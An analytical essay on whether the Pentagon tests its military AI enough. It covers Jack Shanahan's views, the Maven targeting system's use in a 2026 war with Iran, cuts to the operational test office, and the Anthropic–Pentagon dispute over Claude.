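Shanahan gave little argument that speed and assurance are compatible. Only one of his 12 recommendations, a short paragraph, deals with assurance. He asked for a substantial increase in AI funding but didn't ask for more testers, test ranges or test data. He did propose fielding minimum viable products, keeping developers, testers and users in constant contact, and trying out new technology in experiments and wargames. How well this approach works depends largely on what early users can discover.

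### What early users can discover

At the 2019 hearing, Shanahan said that AI is "science fiction" until people get to play with it, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript. He compared the moment to the years between the world wars and wanted operators and analysts to experiment. He expected the early versions to disappoint them, as Maven's first algorithms were meant to.

Maven's first deployment produced useful complaints, such as reports of flickering boxes. Many of the software's errors also did little harm, because an analyst watching the same video could see that a box was around a tree. But complaints are a biased sample of errors, because users can report the false alarms they notice but not a person whom both they and the software missed. To measure misses, testers still need video in which someone has already marked everything the software should detect.

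Fielding AI early is much more dangerous when the military uses its output to choose strike targets, because people may discover a wrong target only after the attack, or never. Having a human approve each strike helps only if that person catches mistakes. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and 10 are wrong. Reviewers who catch nine errors in ten would miss one bad target. If they are tired, or have got used to the software being right, they may catch only half and miss five. A test of the software alone would give the same score of 99 percent in both cases. At half an hour per target, careful review of all 1,000 would occupy about 42 reviewers working 12-hour shifts.

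So Shanahan's reply is convincing for a tool that helps analysts watch video, but much less so for one that helps choose targets. One way around this is to run new software alongside an operation without acting on its output, as Maven reportedly did at first. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), both former Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation, make a similar proposal in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They would let frontline units serve as "living testbeds", provided the trials are controlled and reversible, a condition that a strike can't meet.

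Shanahan also wrote that managing risk depends on "knowing who can accept what risks (and at what level)". He didn't say who those people should be. Presumably the head of an intelligence team could accept flickering boxes, while someone much more senior would have to approve using unproven software for targeting. But whoever accepts a risk has to know roughly how large it is, and that knowledge comes mainly from testing.

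### The race with China

In the same testimony, Shanahan worried that the United States and China would each rush out AI that was "untested, unproven, and potentially unsafe". He called for talks between the two countries to prevent a "race to the bottom". Yet he also wrote that the United States "cannot afford to slow down".

By April 2025, Shanahan was putting more weight on the danger of haste. He told a CNAS audience that it was "risky" to field AI as fast as possible for fear of losing to China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He warned that troops would find in battle that the systems "don't work as intended" and that the enemy would try to counter them. If he is right, skipping tests may not give the military an advantage.

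In 2023, Shanahan cited the war in Ukraine as persuasive evidence that the side that adapts fastest, including by updating its AI models, stands to gain an advantage. A rough system today can be better than a good one next year. But Ukrainian units get feedback from combat every day, while a peacetime military could field a weak system and not find out for years. That makes realistic testing more important for the United States, though it doesn't settle how much delay that testing justifies.

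### Does testing slow adoption or speed it up?

Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz argued in *Building Trust through Testing* (2020) that better testing would speed up the military's adoption of AI, because people won't rely on a system without some reason to trust it. Schmidt and Guertin likewise write that cutting tests can slow adoption because commanders hesitate to use systems whose limits they don't know.

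People should trust military AI only as much as its performance warrants. Schmidt and Guertin warn that without rigorous testing, users may distrust AI that works or rely on it when they shouldn't. In 2024, Maven was reportedly about 60 percent correct in identifying tanks in good weather and 30 percent in snow. If half the days were snowy, the average would be 45 percent, and an operator who knew only that figure would trust the software too much in snow and too little in good weather. With separate scores for each condition, the operator would know when to double-check the software's results.

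Some evidence supports the claim about speed. Maven's first users disconnected software that annoyed them, and the team had to win them back. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test in repeated rounds and get continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It hadn't addressed any of them by August 2026, according to a letter from lawmakers released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

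But armed forces can also adopt a system quickly without good evidence, especially in wartime. Under high pressure, people may trust impressive software too much. Testing probably speeds up justified reliance, but it may well slow down unjustified reliance, which is part of its purpose.

### The cuts to the operational test office

Seven weeks after Shanahan said the Pentagon wasn't well positioned to test AI, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E. His memo of 27 May, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of fielding weapons quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

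The case for cutting the staff of the Pentagon's testing-oversight office has some merit. The services run the tests themselves, and a former senior defense official thought the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). The official would have worried more about a change in testing standards. Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall valued the office but called it "burdensome" and said that scaling it back "might make some sense", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

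Schmidt and Guertin, the office's two previous directors, objected that it was losing experienced people before automated tools could replace them, which could leave the military with "neither people nor technology" to evaluate its next AI systems. CBS News reported in June 2025 that a third former director, Robert Behler, doubted that about 30 people could do everything the law requires. Shanahan does not appear to have commented publicly on the cuts.

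A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) largely supported the critics. The office had streamlined some processes, but its staff told auditors that they now had more programs to oversee, sometimes in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. The number of programs on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The Pentagon has since restored some of the jobs. According to GAO's figures, the office had 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. (Other counts put the original number as high as 126.)

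All this is good evidence of lost capacity, but it doesn't show that a faulty weapon has reached troops because of the cuts. Outsiders would now find that harder to check because, according to the lawmakers' letter, the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. The public learned of the Q-53 radar's failings from one of those reports.

The cuts also make Shanahan's idea of putting testers in combat units riskier. Those testers would need an outside check, and DOT&E, which was an obvious candidate to provide it, now has fewer people.

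### "No LLM, anywhere, in its current form"

In February 2026, Shanahan entered a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in doing either, but insisted on using the model "for all lawful purposes". Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*).

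The day before the deadline, Shanahan sided with Anthropic on LinkedIn. He wrote that "No LLM, anywhere, in its current form" should be considered for a fully lethal autonomous weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. Marcus reprinted the post with Shanahan's permission in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. Shanahan had been on the other side of a similar argument in 2018, when protests by Google employees led the company to leave Maven. He said he had more sympathy for Anthropic than he had for Google.

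He also wrote that such models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", a judgment that covers much more than autonomous weapons. News Controller's *Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat* (2026), apparently a repost of another outlet's article, has a longer version of his statement. In it he called over-reliance on the models "a recipe for catastrophe" and said something had gone wrong "during the rush to roll out the models".

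These are the judgments of an experienced official, who cited no test results. He was also judging the models of February 2026, and AI companies have since released much more capable ones. But a model can get much better at mathematics or programming without anyone learning how it behaves when an enemy feeds it false data. To answer his objection, testers would need evidence about the weapon and the conditions in which it would operate.

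Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thinks that barring the models only from autonomous weapons is too lenient. If they are too unreliable for those weapons, she argues, they are also too unreliable to help people choose targets, because people tend to defer to a machine's advice. Her argument goes too far if reviewers check each target against independent sources. But the military would have to measure how well they check, since having a human in the loop isn't evidence that the checks are done well.

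### Maven in the Iran war

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and President Trump ordered the government to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. On 28 February, the United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was by then deeply integrated into Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. Shanahan told the paper that the system combines intelligence from many sensors into a single picture for troops. He also discussed the war on a Council on Foreign Relations panel more than three months after it began.

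Maven now does far more than the drone-video software Shanahan fielded in 2017. It helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible without it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the military used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems by September. An undetected fault could therefore affect more of the military's work than before.

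Little is publicly known about how the Pentagon tested this version of Maven, and it does not appear to have published any results. The AI chief, Stanley (2026), told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the war was validating the Maven team's approach "in real time". He reported four times as many users, eight times as much daily AI data consumption, and a drop from weeks to hours in the time needed to synchronize targeting. Heavy use suggests that people find the system helpful, which is part of validation. But Stanley's figures measure use and speed, not how often the proposed targets were wrong.

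Congress may not know much about how the military uses AI. The leaders of the House defense committee didn't know how it was being used in the war, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told lawmakers in September that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control.

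Pentagon policy has meanwhile moved toward fielding AI faster. Under a strategy released in January 2026, a Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements that aren't set by law, and the department must adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They also say that a presidential memorandum in June made "assurance" one of its four pillars but named no office to provide it and directed no money to it. Thirty days might be enough to test a model that summarizes paperwork, but it is very little time to find out how a new model changes the decisions of people who choose targets. There is no public evidence that the board waived any test of Maven.

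The worst known error of the war was a strike on a primary school in Minab on the war's first day, which killed more than 170 people, mostly students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. No published investigation has attributed the strike to inadequate testing. If outdated intelligence was the cause, a model could have passed every accuracy test and still put the school on a target list. To catch that kind of error, testers would have to examine the model, the age of the data and how people check the data.
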